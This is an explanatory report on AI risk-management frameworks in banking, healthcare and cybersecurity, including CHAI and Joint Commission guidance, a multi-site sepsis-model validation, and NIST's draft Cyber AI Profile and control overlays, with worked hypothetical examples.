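The number of objectives rises sharply as soon as a firm begins to use AI. Suppose a credit union with 40 employees starts using an AI tool to draft advertisements. The tool uses no customer data, and a manager checks every draft. The credit union seems to belong at the Minimal stage, so its list grows from 21 objectives to 126. If it spent four hours assessing and documenting each one, the work would take 504 hours, or almost 13 weeks for one full-time employee.

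That is a lot of work for a tool that is unlikely to do anything worse than produce a bad advertisement. Federal regulators generally excluded banks with $30 billion or less in assets from SR 26-2, but the adoption stage depends on how a firm uses AI, not its size.

Supporters have several replies. The U.S. Treasury presented the resources as particularly helpful to small and mid-sized institutions, which may not be able to afford their own specialists. ICBA's *Treasury initiative to promote AI cybersecurity, risk management* (2026) notes that the association, which represents community banks, provided feedback on the resources, so these banks had some influence on them. CRI mapped the framework to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and to its own earlier profile, so a firm that uses either can reuse some of its existing work. KPMG adds that firms should weigh the value of each piece of evidence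 against the cost of producing it.

These replies answer much of the objection, provided that firms feel free to leave out some objectives. The credit union could reasonably start with those on acceptable use, privacy and vendors, and postpone the rest until it uses AI for more important work. That choice would be harder to justify if an examiner or business partner treated all 126 objectives as requirements.

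### Voluntary guidance in a supervised industry

ZwillGen calls the framework "soft law" and thinks it could become a reference point for examinations, internal audits and contracts even if no regulator formally adopts it. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly says that state regulators look to such guidance for signs of emerging best practice. A large bank might also require its chatbot vendor by contract to follow the framework.

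The effect will probably be weaker. Treasury stressed "practical implementation rather than prescriptive requirements", and the federal agencies have just made their own model guidance less prescriptive. The OCC tells examiners to use judgement and to consider a bank's size, complexity and risk profile. An examiner who treated the 230 voluntary objectives as a checklist would go against that policy.

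Although the guidance is flexible, supervision of banks is not light. Six people interviewed for *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) said banking regulators are stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have usable tools. Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* notes that FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms, applies its existing rules to generative AI. A bank could still get into trouble for misleading customers even if it documented every control objective.

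The framework can also become outdated quickly. KPMG lists SR 11-7 among its references, but regulators replaced that guidance with SR 26-2 two months after the framework came out. Banks using the February version should therefore check it against the new guidance.

Some risks cannot be managed by a single bank alone. If 100 banks used the same vendor's model for their chatbots, each could apply the framework carefully and all 100 chatbots could still fail at once. CRI acknowledges that practices at individual institutions may not fully address this kind of risk and asks regulators to examine it across the financial system.

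### Fair lending and explanations

KPMG lists banks, insurers, investment firms and trade associations among the participants, but no consumer groups. That omission matters most for lending, as it would for tenant screening. Loan applicants already have some legal protection outside the framework. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, whether or not they use AI.

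The framework helps a bank find such laws and keep up with them. Map 4.1.3, one of the objectives Braswell summarises, covers telling the relevant people about legal risks and changes in the law. But the framework does not specify what result is lawful. Suppose the credit model is not given applicants' race but approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. Recording the gap would satisfy the wording of Measure 2.11 in the AI RMF, as it did in the hiring example.

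Lawyers disagree about when a gap produced by a neutral rule counts as illegal discrimination, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. State laws may be stricter. A voluntary framework for the whole country can't settle the legal question, but it could recommend that banks investigate large gaps and look for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap.

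The chatbot can raise the same issue. judeper's *Control 2.11*, an unofficial guide to AI controls, says the federal lending law applies when AI influences credit decisions. If the chatbot told a customer who lives on public benefits not to bother applying for a loan, the bank might have a fair-lending problem even though no application reached the credit model. The bank should test what the chatbot tells people about borrowing, or have it pass those questions to staff.

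Explaining a model's decisions is the hardest part. CRI told the Financial Stability Board that banks may be unable to show exactly how an advanced model reaches a decision. It wants supervisors to put less weight on complete technical transparency and more on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. This approach is sensible for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, and for many fraud detectors, which a bank can judge largely by how much fraud they catch and how many honest customers they stop.

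Accuracy tests are not enough when a bank refuses a loan. Even if they showed that the credit model was right 95% of the time, a rejected applicant would still be entitled to the reasons for that particular refusal. The bank does not need to understand every calculation to identify the factors that lowered a score most, but it has to show that its method identifies the right ones. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, has studied the use of such methods in lending and their implications for consumer disclosures. If the bank can't find a reliable method for its credit model, it should use a simpler model, even if the complex one predicts defaults slightly better.

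## Healthcare assurance frameworks aligned with the NIST framework

For much of their AI, hospitals have no equivalent of the examiners who can ask a bank how it tested its credit model. Private groups have tried to fill this gap while federal regulation lags, as Hughes (2026) reports in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification*. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is one of the largest. It dates from 2021 and has more than 3,000 members, including health systems, technology companies and patient groups, according to ESG Dive.

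These groups offer assurance, meaning evidence given to someone else that a system is fit for its use. A hospital that tests an AI tool and decides to switch it on is managing its own risk. If it gives the results to an outside reviewer, who checks them and reports to patients or an insurer, it is providing assurance. The same work can serve both purposes. For example, CHAI's *Responsible AI Guidance* includes a checklist that a team uses first to review itself and then to report to an independent reviewer.

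According to *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), assurance can take place throughout development and be more constructive than an audit, which usually happens after deployment and can be more punitive. An outside assurer is also more likely to be impartial than the team that built or bought the tool.

### The 2023 blueprint

CHAI published its first major document, the *Blueprint for Trustworthy AI Implementation Guidance and Assurance for Healthcare* (2023), less than three months after NIST released the AI RMF. CHAI had reason to worry about the quality of medical AI. The *Blueprint* cites a review of 415 published models for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting patients' risk from medical images, which found that none of the models met its intended purpose.

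The coalition deliberately followed NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and interpreted each for medicine.

| NIST characteristic | What CHAI adds for healthcare |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Becomes part of a broader requirement that a tool be useful |
| Safe | Patients should do no worse than they would without the tool |
| Accountable and transparent | Developers disclose a model's purpose, training data and performance |
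| Explainable and interpretable | Doctors need to understand the model in general and its result for the current patient |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Developers look for groups with too little data to judge performance, such as American Samoan patients |
| Secure and resilient | A failing tool degrades safely, because hospitals depend on its being available |
| Privacy-enhanced | Hospitals follow existing health privacy law |

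The most important addition is usefulness. A useful tool must be valid and reliable, and also testable, easy to use and beneficial to patients or the delivery of care. An accurate model can lack this benefit if, for example, it warns of an infection an hour after the doctor has ordered antibiotics.

The blueprint describes NIST's four functions but does not work through their subcategories, so it is not a profile by the test used earlier. A hospital could use it to interpret "valid" or "fair", but not to find where its own practices fall short of the AI RMF.

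### Assurance laboratories and model cards

CHAI also proposed independent assurance laboratories. Developers and health systems would submit tools, and a laboratory would test them on data from participating hospitals and report the results in a standard format. Standard contracts would save each hospital from negotiating its own data-sharing terms. A public registry, similar to the one for clinical trials, would let patients look up the tools their hospital uses. An advisory service would help small and rural hospitals that can't afford their own specialists.

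The laboratories would need to be free of conflicts of interest, and CHAI wanted them to set minimum requirements instead of picking winners. The coalition said models should still undergo local validation, using the hospital's own data and working conditions, even when a developer builds them elsewhere.

CHAI's *Assurance Standards Guide* (2024), since renamed the Responsible AI Guide, divides an AI tool's life into six stages: define the problem, design the system, engineer it, assess it, run a pilot, and deploy and monitor it. For each stage, it lists considerations under five principles, such as safety and fairness. Its main addition to the AI RMF is a fixed sequence with decision points. A hospital decides after the assessment whether to run a pilot, and after the pilot whether to expand. Like NIST, CHAI lets each organisation choose its own risk tolerance.

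The Coalition for Health AI's (CHAI's) Applied Model Card is a form on which a vendor describes a tool. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* recommends such cards for collecting a tool's known risks, biases and limitations. A card makes products easier to compare, but the information comes from the vendor. CHAI's guidance on testing sepsis tools includes a yes-or-no measure of whether this information is available, so a vendor could pass that measure with a complete card that contains wrong numbers.

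### The Joint Commission's guidance and certification

The Joint Commission is an independent body that sets standards for hospitals and accredits them. It partnered with CHAI in June 2025, and the two published guidance that September. The guidance has seven elements and covers both clinical and administrative tools, such as scheduling or billing software. The table matches the elements to NIST's functions only approximately, because the guidance does not refer to NIST's subcategories.

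| Element | What the hospital does | Closest function |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and governance | Puts qualified people in charge and keeps its board informed | Govern |
| Privacy and transparency | Tells patients, when appropriate, that AI directly affects their care | Govern |
| Data security | Encrypts patient data and limits what vendors may do with it | Manage |
| Quality monitoring | Tests tools locally, most often those that influence clinical decisions | Measure |
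| Blinded reporting | Shares AI-related safety events without revealing its identity | Manage |
| Risk and bias assessment | Asks how the vendor tested for bias, then checks its own patients' results | Map and Measure |
| Education and training | Trains staff on each tool they use and its limits | Govern |

Blinded reporting is the part of the guidance that goes furthest beyond the AI RMF. One hospital may see a rare failure once and dismiss it, while an organisation that collects reports from hundreds of hospitals could spot a pattern. The guidance suggests using existing reporting channels, and one of them, ECRI's reporting network, opened to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

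The law firm Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* says that the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance builds directly on NIST's core principles. The Joint Commission and CHAI describe a looser connection, listing the AI RMF as one of several frameworks that the Joint Commission reviewed.

In May 2026, CHAI (2026) released playbooks, developed with the help of more than 100 healthcare organisations, with baseline controls in eight areas, from AI policy to vendor management. The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification the following week. According to Olsen (2026), the commission's leaders designed it to suit small rural clinics as well as major health systems. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certification.

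The Joint Commission certifies a hospital's governance, safeguards, monitoring and training. It does not validate individual products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 does not validate individual products either.

Cybersecurity has separate guidance. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) adapts the AI RMF and existing health cybersecurity practices to AI supply chains. It warns that hospitals often can't see which subcontractors or open-source components a vendor's product depends on. Another of the council's guides covers lists of AI components, checks after updates, and the danger of many hospitals depending on the same supplier. NIST plans to address similar supply-chain visibility for infrastructure operators.

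### One sepsis model in four health systems

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, so a reliable early warning could save lives.

Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In later independent tests, this first model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The AUC, a common measure of model quality, is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

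Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model first. The researchers calculated scores from both versions every 15 minutes and ignored any prediction made after a patient already met the criteria for sepsis. To compare the sites, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

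| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and its AUCs were close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own tests. But a hospital could not have used Epic's figures for average performance to choose an alarm threshold. At MetroHealth's threshold of 35, Michigan would have missed even more than the 40% of cases it missed at 14. If Emory had used Michigan's threshold, its staff would have received many more alarms.

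The AUC can also mislead because it doesn't account for how common sepsis is. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients developed sepsis than in Oregon. Sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth, so even a low false-alarm rate produced many false alarms for each real case.

The 60% figure also overstates the model's performance. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they are counted as misses, the model would warn staff about roughly 42% of all cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

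Even good predictions may not help patients. AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a federal evidence review, found that recent studies do not show that sepsis prediction and recognition practices reduce deaths or shorten hospital stays for adults. Wong and colleagues measured the accuracy and timing of predictions, so their results don't change that conclusion.

Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them internally. In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Some of those may have tested the original and found it adequate, but nearly three years after the upgrade, many hospitals were relying on a version that did worse than the new one at all four sites in the study.

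### Testing the sepsis tool in a hospital

In CHAI's first stage, a hospital that wants to buy a sepsis model works out why patients get treatment late. If the laboratory takes four hours to return blood tests, a faster laboratory might help more than any model. An alert makes more sense if nurses are missing early signs. The hospital then decides who will receive the alerts and what they should do, and asks the vendor to provide a model card and tune the model on local data.

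The hospital then assesses the model by running it for 90 days and recording its alerts without showing them to staff. Of 5,000 patients, 200 develop sepsis. The hospital compares two thresholds.

| Threshold | Cases flagged in advance | False alarms | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 120 of 200 | 480 | About 5 | 20% |
| Low | 180 of 200 | 1,620 | 18 | 10% |

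The low threshold catches 60 more cases but produces 1,140 more false alarms, or 19 for each extra case. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for sepsis tools recommends measuring the share of correct alarms at the threshold that catches 90% of cases, which is the low threshold here. This gives hospitals a common basis for comparing products and is more specific than anything in the AI RMF. However, the framework does not set an acceptable share, so the hospital must decide whether its nurses can handle 18 false alarms a day without starting to ignore every alarm.

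The hospital should also check groups of patients separately. CHAI suggests searching automatically for groups in which a model does badly. Its example is people with cirrhosis, a liver disease, whom a standard check by age or sex might miss. Suppose the model at the high threshold flags only six of 20 sepsis patients with cirrhosis. If its true detection rate for these patients were 60%, it would flag six or fewer less than 1% of the time. But a search through 200 groups would probably turn up one or two such results by chance, so the hospital should confirm the problem on new patients before acting on it.

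The hospital then pilots the high threshold on two wards, measuring how quickly patients with sepsis get antibiotics and whether false alarms cause harm. Suppose 10% of patients with false alarms received antibiotics during the silent test, and 16% do once staff can see the alerts. Across 480 false alarms, that's about 29 more people taking antibiotics they probably didn't need. The hospital has to weigh this against any faster treatment of sepsis. It should also allow for the season, since a winter pilot and a summer test could differ for reasons unrelated to the model.

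After a wider launch, staff track missed cases, false alarms and how often clinicians dismiss alerts. They repeat the silent test after a major update. CHAI's framework has spaces for how often to monitor each measure and whether the vendor or the hospital is responsible, but CHAI has left them blank, so the hospital should settle both in its contract.

### Where the FDA's authority begins

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, which depends mainly on whether its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The definition covers a model that looks for tumours in scans, but not software that schedules appointments or sends bills. Since 2016, the law has also excluded some software that advises clinicians, if they can review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software. The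 exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images.

A sepsis alert is harder to classify because it is meant as advice to a clinician, but a nurse with a few minutes to respond may be unable to check a score that combines dozens of measurements. The hospital should ask the vendor whether its product is a regulated device and, if not, why. The answer affects what evidence the vendor must have and where the hospital reports failures.

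A product under the FDA's authority may still be unsuitable for a particular hospital. Joint Commission and CHAI warn that even an authorised tool can disrupt clinical work and lead to errors. The limits of the FDA's authority may also change for newer systems. In October 2026, hospitals gave the FDA their views on possible frameworks for devices that use generative AI, according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026).

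### Who should assure medical AI

CHAI bases its case for outside reviewers on medicine's history of external review, which already covers drugs and many devices. It argues that independent experts find flaws and biases that developers overlook. Much hospital AI is outside the FDA's authority, so without private reviewers some tools would get no external review.

Federal health officials have objected that a private coalition could become an unofficial regulator without the public accountability of a government agency. Yet Healthcare Dive reported that an FDA director had earlier joined the coalition's first board as a non-voting member, when the coalition aimed to help create a network of assurance laboratories. The Joint Commission's involvement makes the officials' concern more serious, because a hospital may find it hard to ignore voluntary advice from the body that accredits it. When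 the two bodies announced their partnership, the Joint Commission (2025) spoke of spreading their guidance to more than 80% of US healthcare organisations.

Smaller companies worry about cost and about their competitors' influence. Google, Microsoft and Optum all took part in the work behind the 2023 blueprint. If a laboratory charged $50,000 to test a product, a start-up with five hospital customers would pay $10,000 per customer, while a vendor with 700 would pay about $71. Large companies could thus support strict testing in good faith and still benefit from it.

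CHAI can reply that anyone can join, its guidance is voluntary, and the blueprint warned against placing excessive requirements on health systems. A respected test could also help a start-up, which would otherwise have to convince each hospital separately. These replies are reasonable, but open membership does not show who would pay for a laboratory or appoint its managers. A laboratory that depended on fees from large vendors would have a conflict of interest even if start-ups belonged to the coalition.

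The certification avoids part of the dispute because the Joint Commission judges hospitals, not products. It also has competitors. URAC, another accreditation body, awarded its first healthcare AI accreditations to three organisations in August, as Pennic (2026) reports in *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*. The American College of Radiology launched a programme for radiology facilities in December, with ten pilot sites due to start in 2027, according to Jeffries (2026) in *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*. Competition makes it harder for any one group to control the market, but it could also tempt hospitals and vendors to choose the easiest certificate.

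The sepsis study supports a limited role for laboratories. A central test could not have determined that Michigan should set its threshold at 14 and Emory at 37, so large hospitals need to run their own tests regardless of what a laboratory reports. Small hospitals often have too few cases to do this. If a rural hospital sees ten cases of sepsis in a year and the model catches six, the model's true detection rate could plausibly range from about 26% to 88%. That hospital needs pooled results from similar hospitals, whether a private laboratory or a public agency collects them.

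## Cybersecurity profiles and control overlays for AI systems

A hospital that has tested its sepsis model still has to stop outsiders from tampering with it or stealing the patient records it uses. NIST is writing two kinds of guidance on securing AI systems. A profile of its Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) ranks outcomes, such as giving people access only to the records they need. A control overlay specifies the safeguards, called controls, that produce those outcomes, such as reviewing every account's permissions each quarter.

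The difference between outcomes and controls matters when someone checks the work. Two hospitals could both claim to limit access, one by reviewing permissions every quarter and the other by trusting department heads to report who has left. An assessor given only the outcome would have to judge whether each method was good enough, but one given a control requiring quarterly reviews could ask for the last four. Outcomes, however, leave room for a different safeguard where the usual one would do harm. For example, locking an account after five wrong passwords might lock out a nurse in an emergency.

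NIST has not finished the Cyber AI Profile, now called the Cyber SI Profile, or any of its overlays for AI.

### Three focus areas

Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, go through all 106 subcategories of the CSF, which fall under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. They assume that an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme, and they add what AI changes. They sort the changes into three focus areas:

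- Secure: protecting the organisation's own AI systems, including models, training data, prompts and suppliers.
- Defend: using AI for cyber defence, for example to pick out real attacks from thousands of alerts, and managing the risks of relying on it.
- Thwart: withstanding attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing phishing emails or find weaknesses faster.

An organisation that uses no AI can skip most of the first two areas but not the third, since its attackers may use AI.

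Each subcategory has a row in a table, with a column for general points and one for each focus area. A focus area's cell contains a priority, considerations specific to AI, and references to other standards. Cells for Defend may also include opportunities to use AI. The priorities are 1 (high), 2 (moderate) and 3 (foundational). Megas and colleagues call setting them a "subjective exercise" and expect organisations to adjust them. They also stress that a "foundational" outcome may be less urgent but is not low priority.

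The draft is a Community Profile of the CSF, not yet of the AI RMF. Megas and colleagues do not connect its rows to the AI RMF's subcategories, but they note that the AI RMF is under revision and plan to include it in a future version.

### One outcome in all three areas

Under PR.AA-05, a Protect subcategory, an organisation sets, enforces and reviews permissions. It gives each person or program only the access it needs (the principle of least privilege) and separates duties so that no one person controls a whole sensitive process.

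| Focus area | Priority | What Megas and colleagues add |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 1 | AI systems can interact in complex and unpredictable ways, so they may need their own access policies |
| Defend | 2 | AI can flag unusual logins that older rules would miss. The organisation should review the privileges of its defensive AI agents periodically |
| Thwart | 1 | Standard practices apply, but they need attention because attackers may use AI to steal or guess credentials on a large scale |

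Secure and Thwart both have priority 1, but for different reasons. Secure requires the organisation to write rules for a new kind of user, while Thwart requires it to enforce its existing rules soon. A manager could not tell from the priorities alone which area needs a new policy.

### The 2026 working sessions

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft and held three online working sessions about them between 28 April and 12 May 2026. Many commenters found the priorities unclear. For the first session, NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) offered four options: define the three priority levels better, add a fourth level for work that must come first, replace the priorities with a rating of how much AI changes each outcome, or drop the priorities, which is the option NIST prefers.

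That preference is surprising, because Megas and colleagues describe Community Profiles in the draft itself as a way to prioritise cybersecurity outcomes in a specific context. NIST now argues that ranking is optional and suits a profile for one sector better than a profile for a technology that every sector uses. A hospital and a shop have different priorities. A company that combined the Cyber AI Profile with a profile for its own sector could end up with two conflicting rankings. Any ranking would also become outdated quickly as AI changes. NIST previously left priorities out of its profiles for hybrid satellite networks and for positioning and timing services.

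These are good reasons not to impose one ranking on everyone, but without one, each organisation would have to rank 106 outcomes itself, which would be hardest for small firms. The third option would have kept some of the help that a shared ranking gives. How much AI changes an outcome probably varies less between sectors than how urgent the outcome is, so NIST could rate the change once for all sectors. From that rating, the manager in the example would see that Secure needs a new policy and Thwart does not.

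Such ratings would still be easy to get wrong. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) slides include a mock-up for a neighbouring outcome, on managing identities and credentials. Its rating is "minimal" for Secure, where AI systems may need their own credentials, and "substantial" for Thwart, where standard practices apply. These ratings seem reversed, though they may only be placeholders.

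Commenters also disliked the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which appears throughout the draft. Some organisations already use the phrase for their own rules, and in regulated industries it could refer to legal requirements. NIST meant that AI makes no material difference to the outcome. For example, encrypting a model's weights (the numbers it has learned) is like encrypting any other stored data. NIST now prefers to write that it identified no AI-specific considerations for the cybersecurity programme.

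The new phrase is clearer, but NIST's preferred definition of it describes the existing programme's activities as "sufficient for AI systems". That is a stronger claim than a failure to identify problems can support. An alternative definition included a reminder for organisations to make sure their safeguards cover AI components, the connections between them, and their outputs. That reminder seems worth keeping, because a company can have a sound encryption policy and forget to apply it to a new model.

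The second session covered AI agents and zero trust, a security approach that trusts no user or device by default. For the third session, NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) covered who should do the work. NIST prefers to add four roles based on the AI RMF: developers, deployers, end users, and the managers and directors who govern the organisation. A company could then show an auditor who is responsible for each outcome. NIST concedes that assigning roles to every subcategory could make the profile more complicated and less flexible, since companies divide jobs differently.

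Commenters disagreed about AI bills of materials, which list what an AI product contains. Some considered them necessary for tracing where a model and its data came from, while others thought the standards and tools were too immature. NIST prefers to define a minimum list and suggests 15 possible elements, including the model's version, its sources of training data and its built-in prompts. It admits that this work could distract from the profile's main purpose. It also plans to release the final profile as a spreadsheet alongside the PDF, so that users can filter the rows they need.

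The next step is an initial public draft, which NIST planned to release in 2026. It does not appear to have come out by early December, and the NCCoE project page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" in November. NIST's roadmap also includes a third workshop and possibly a second public draft before the final version.

### How tailoring produces an overlay

SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, groups them into families. AC-06, on least privilege, belongs to the access control family. Some controls have enhancements, which add to the control and are numbered in brackets. For instance, SC-07 protects a system's boundary, and SC-07(10) adds protection against unauthorized removal of data. Many controls contain blanks, called parameters, for details such as how often to run a scan.

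An organisation needs only part of the catalogue for any one system. It first rates the system as low, moderate or high impact, depending on how much damage a security failure could do. It then takes the matching baseline, a set of controls selected by NIST, and tailors it. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, tailoring for an overlay can involve selecting controls, modifying them, adding guidance for a particular application and setting values that the controls leave open.

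Organisations can each tailor security controls for themselves, or a group can do it once and share the result as an overlay. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, the August 2025 notice that launched the AI overlay project, describes overlays as "fully-specified sets" of controls, enhancements and guidance. Overlays save organisations from duplicating work and give assessors a common starting point. NIST does not require anyone to use its AI overlays.

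### Five use cases and one outline

NIST began the overlay project after people at a workshop on the Cyber AI Profile asked for more practical guidance. NIST expects AI systems to need largely the same controls as other software, adjusted for the particular weaknesses of AI. The project has five use cases, which NIST plans to cover in four overlays and an introductory volume on methods.

| Use case | What it covers | Planned volume | Standing, December 2026 |
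|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI | Models that forecast or classify, such as software that screens CVs | IR 8605A | Annotated outline, January 2026 |
| Generative AI | Assistants that use large language models | IR 8605B | Planned |
| AI developers | Security practices for those who build models | IR 8605C | Planned |
| Single agent | One AI agent that acts with limited supervision | IR 8605D | Planned |
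| Multiple agents | Several agents that work together | IR 8605D | Planned |

There is no full draft of any overlay yet. NIST first hoped to publish one early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, but in the January outline it moved the date to between April and June 2026. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still had only the concept paper and the outline in early December. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

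In the outline, NIST (2026) starts from its catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems and matches the attacks with controls that could counter them. It then identifies the controls that an organisation should already have, and tailors the selected controls to two uses of predictive AI, namely predicting when equipment will need maintenance and screening job applicants. The outline has sample entries for 11 controls, five of them from the moderate baseline, and lists 48 more candidates.

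The entry for RA-05, on scanning for vulnerabilities, shows what tailoring changes.

| | RA-05 in SP 800-53 | RA-05 in the outline |
|---|---|---|
| When to scan | At a frequency that the organisation fills in, and when new vulnerabilities come to light | Also when the organisation deploys the system and after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline |
| What to scan | The system and its applications | Also machine-learning libraries, model files and computing resources that change over time |
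| Link to AI attacks | None | Two entries in NIST's catalogue of attacks |

This would only partly help the electric utility whose vendor changed its fault detector overnight. Once the utility learned of the update, it would have a reason to scan the new version immediately. But a scan looks for security flaws, and the problem was that the updated detector mistook healthy old transformers for faulty ones. The outline's entry for CM-04, on analysing the impact of changes, fits this case better. NIST notes there that minor configuration changes can significantly alter a model's behaviour, and expands the analysis to include that behaviour.

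The outline is still far from a fully specified set of controls. NIST leaves the requirements in all 11 controls unchanged and fills in only one blank, the scanning frequency in RA-05, where the organisation still chooses the interval for regular scans. The other ten entries only add guidance, often in phrases such as "organizations consider". An assessor can check whether a company ran a scan after changing its model, but would find it harder to check whether it considered something.

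NIST also assumes that users have already implemented the moderate baseline. This is reasonable for a federal agency or a large bank, but a start-up with no security programme would have to build one first, because model-specific protections are of little use if anyone can log in to the server that runs the model. NIST asked for comments on this assumption and may revise it.

The codes for attacks may also need revising, because they come from the 2025 edition of the catalogue. In November 2026, NIST released a draft of the next edition, which focuses on attacks on AI agents and is open for comments until 18 December.

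### An assistant with access to documents

A hypothetical engineering company plans to give its 800 employees an internal assistant that runs on a vendor's large language model. The assistant searches 200,000 company documents, including manuals, contracts and personnel files, and writes an answer from what it finds. Such tools are common enough that NIST has its own, a chatbot that helps find and summarise cybersecurity guidelines.

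Before the launch, testers log in as an ordinary employee and ask the assistant 400 questions about restricted subjects. In 22 cases, it reveals something that the employee has no right to see, such as a colleague's salary. This happens because the assistant's account can open every document, and the assistant uses that access no matter who is asking.

The table follows the problem from the AI RMF down to evidence.

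| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| AI RMF outcome: Measure 2.7 | The company evaluates and documents the assistant's security and resilience |
| CSF outcome: PR.AA-05 | Access follows the principle of least privilege |
| Draft Cyber AI Profile, Secure | The assistant may need its own access policy; priority 1 |
| Control: AC-06 | People, and programs acting for them, get only the access that their tasks require |
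| Tailoring for AI | Each AI service has its own identity and can reach only specific data |
| What the company does | The assistant searches only the documents that the person asking could open |
| Evidence | The access settings, a log of searches and the results of a second test |

Under Measure 2.7, the company looks for the problem, and PR.AA-05 describes what a solution must achieve. The control is the first of the three to require someone to decide what the assistant's account may open. The tailoring in the table comes from the outline for predictive AI. The overlay for generative AI would suit the assistant better, but NIST hasn't drafted it.

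AI makes this control harder to apply. Under PR.DS-10, which covers protecting data in use, Megas and colleagues note that the owner of a conventional database can tightly control what each query returns, whereas an AI system that searches by meaning is less predictable. An employee who asked the assistant whether the Leeds office was doing well might get an answer drawn from a confidential plan to close it. The company should therefore check permissions before any text reaches the model, instead of instructing the model not to reveal confidential information.

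After the repair, the testers repeat the 400 questions and find no leaks. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, or 30 leaks in every 4,000 such questions. The company can be more confident than the test alone would justify, because ordinary software now enforces the permissions the same way every time.

The larger remaining risk is that the permissions themselves are wrong. Suppose a manager saved a list of salaries in a shared folder and forgot about it. No one noticed it among 200,000 documents, but the assistant can find it in seconds while following the access permissions. If the company checked 1,000 documents at random and found four that were open to everyone by mistake, it could expect about 800 in the whole collection. The company should do the permissions review included in PR.AA-05 before the launch, starting with personnel and legal files.

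### Harm without an attacker

Megas and colleagues limit the profile to cybersecurity. The overlays focus on confidentiality, integrity and availability (keeping information secret, unaltered and accessible), but a system can have all three and still harm people.

Suppose an employee asks the assistant how much parental leave the company offers. The assistant finds an old policy and answers 12 weeks, although the company now offers 16, and the employee returns to work a month early. No one attacked the system, and the employee was entitled to read both policies. The draft profile partly addresses such errors. Under GV.OC-04, Megas and colleagues give high priority to telling users about an AI system's limitations and what to do when it makes a mistake. But the company should also measure how often the assistant gets its policies wrong, which falls under Measure 2.5 of the AI RMF, on validity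 and reliability.

A system can also do harm when it works as its owner intended. The company might use the assistant to rank employees for redundancy by summarising their performance reviews. If the reviews note that people on medical leave completed fewer projects, the assistant will probably rank them unfavourably, even if every document is authentic and every search is authorised.

The outline for predictive AI has the same gap, even though NIST chose screening job applicants as one of its two uses. NIST mentions that changes to a system may introduce bias, but none of the 11 sample controls involves comparing results for different groups of applicants. An employer could protect its screening software from every attack in the catalogue and still reject the applicant with a stutter. To find that problem, the employer would need the AI RMF's outcomes on fairness or a hiring framework like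 PEAT's.

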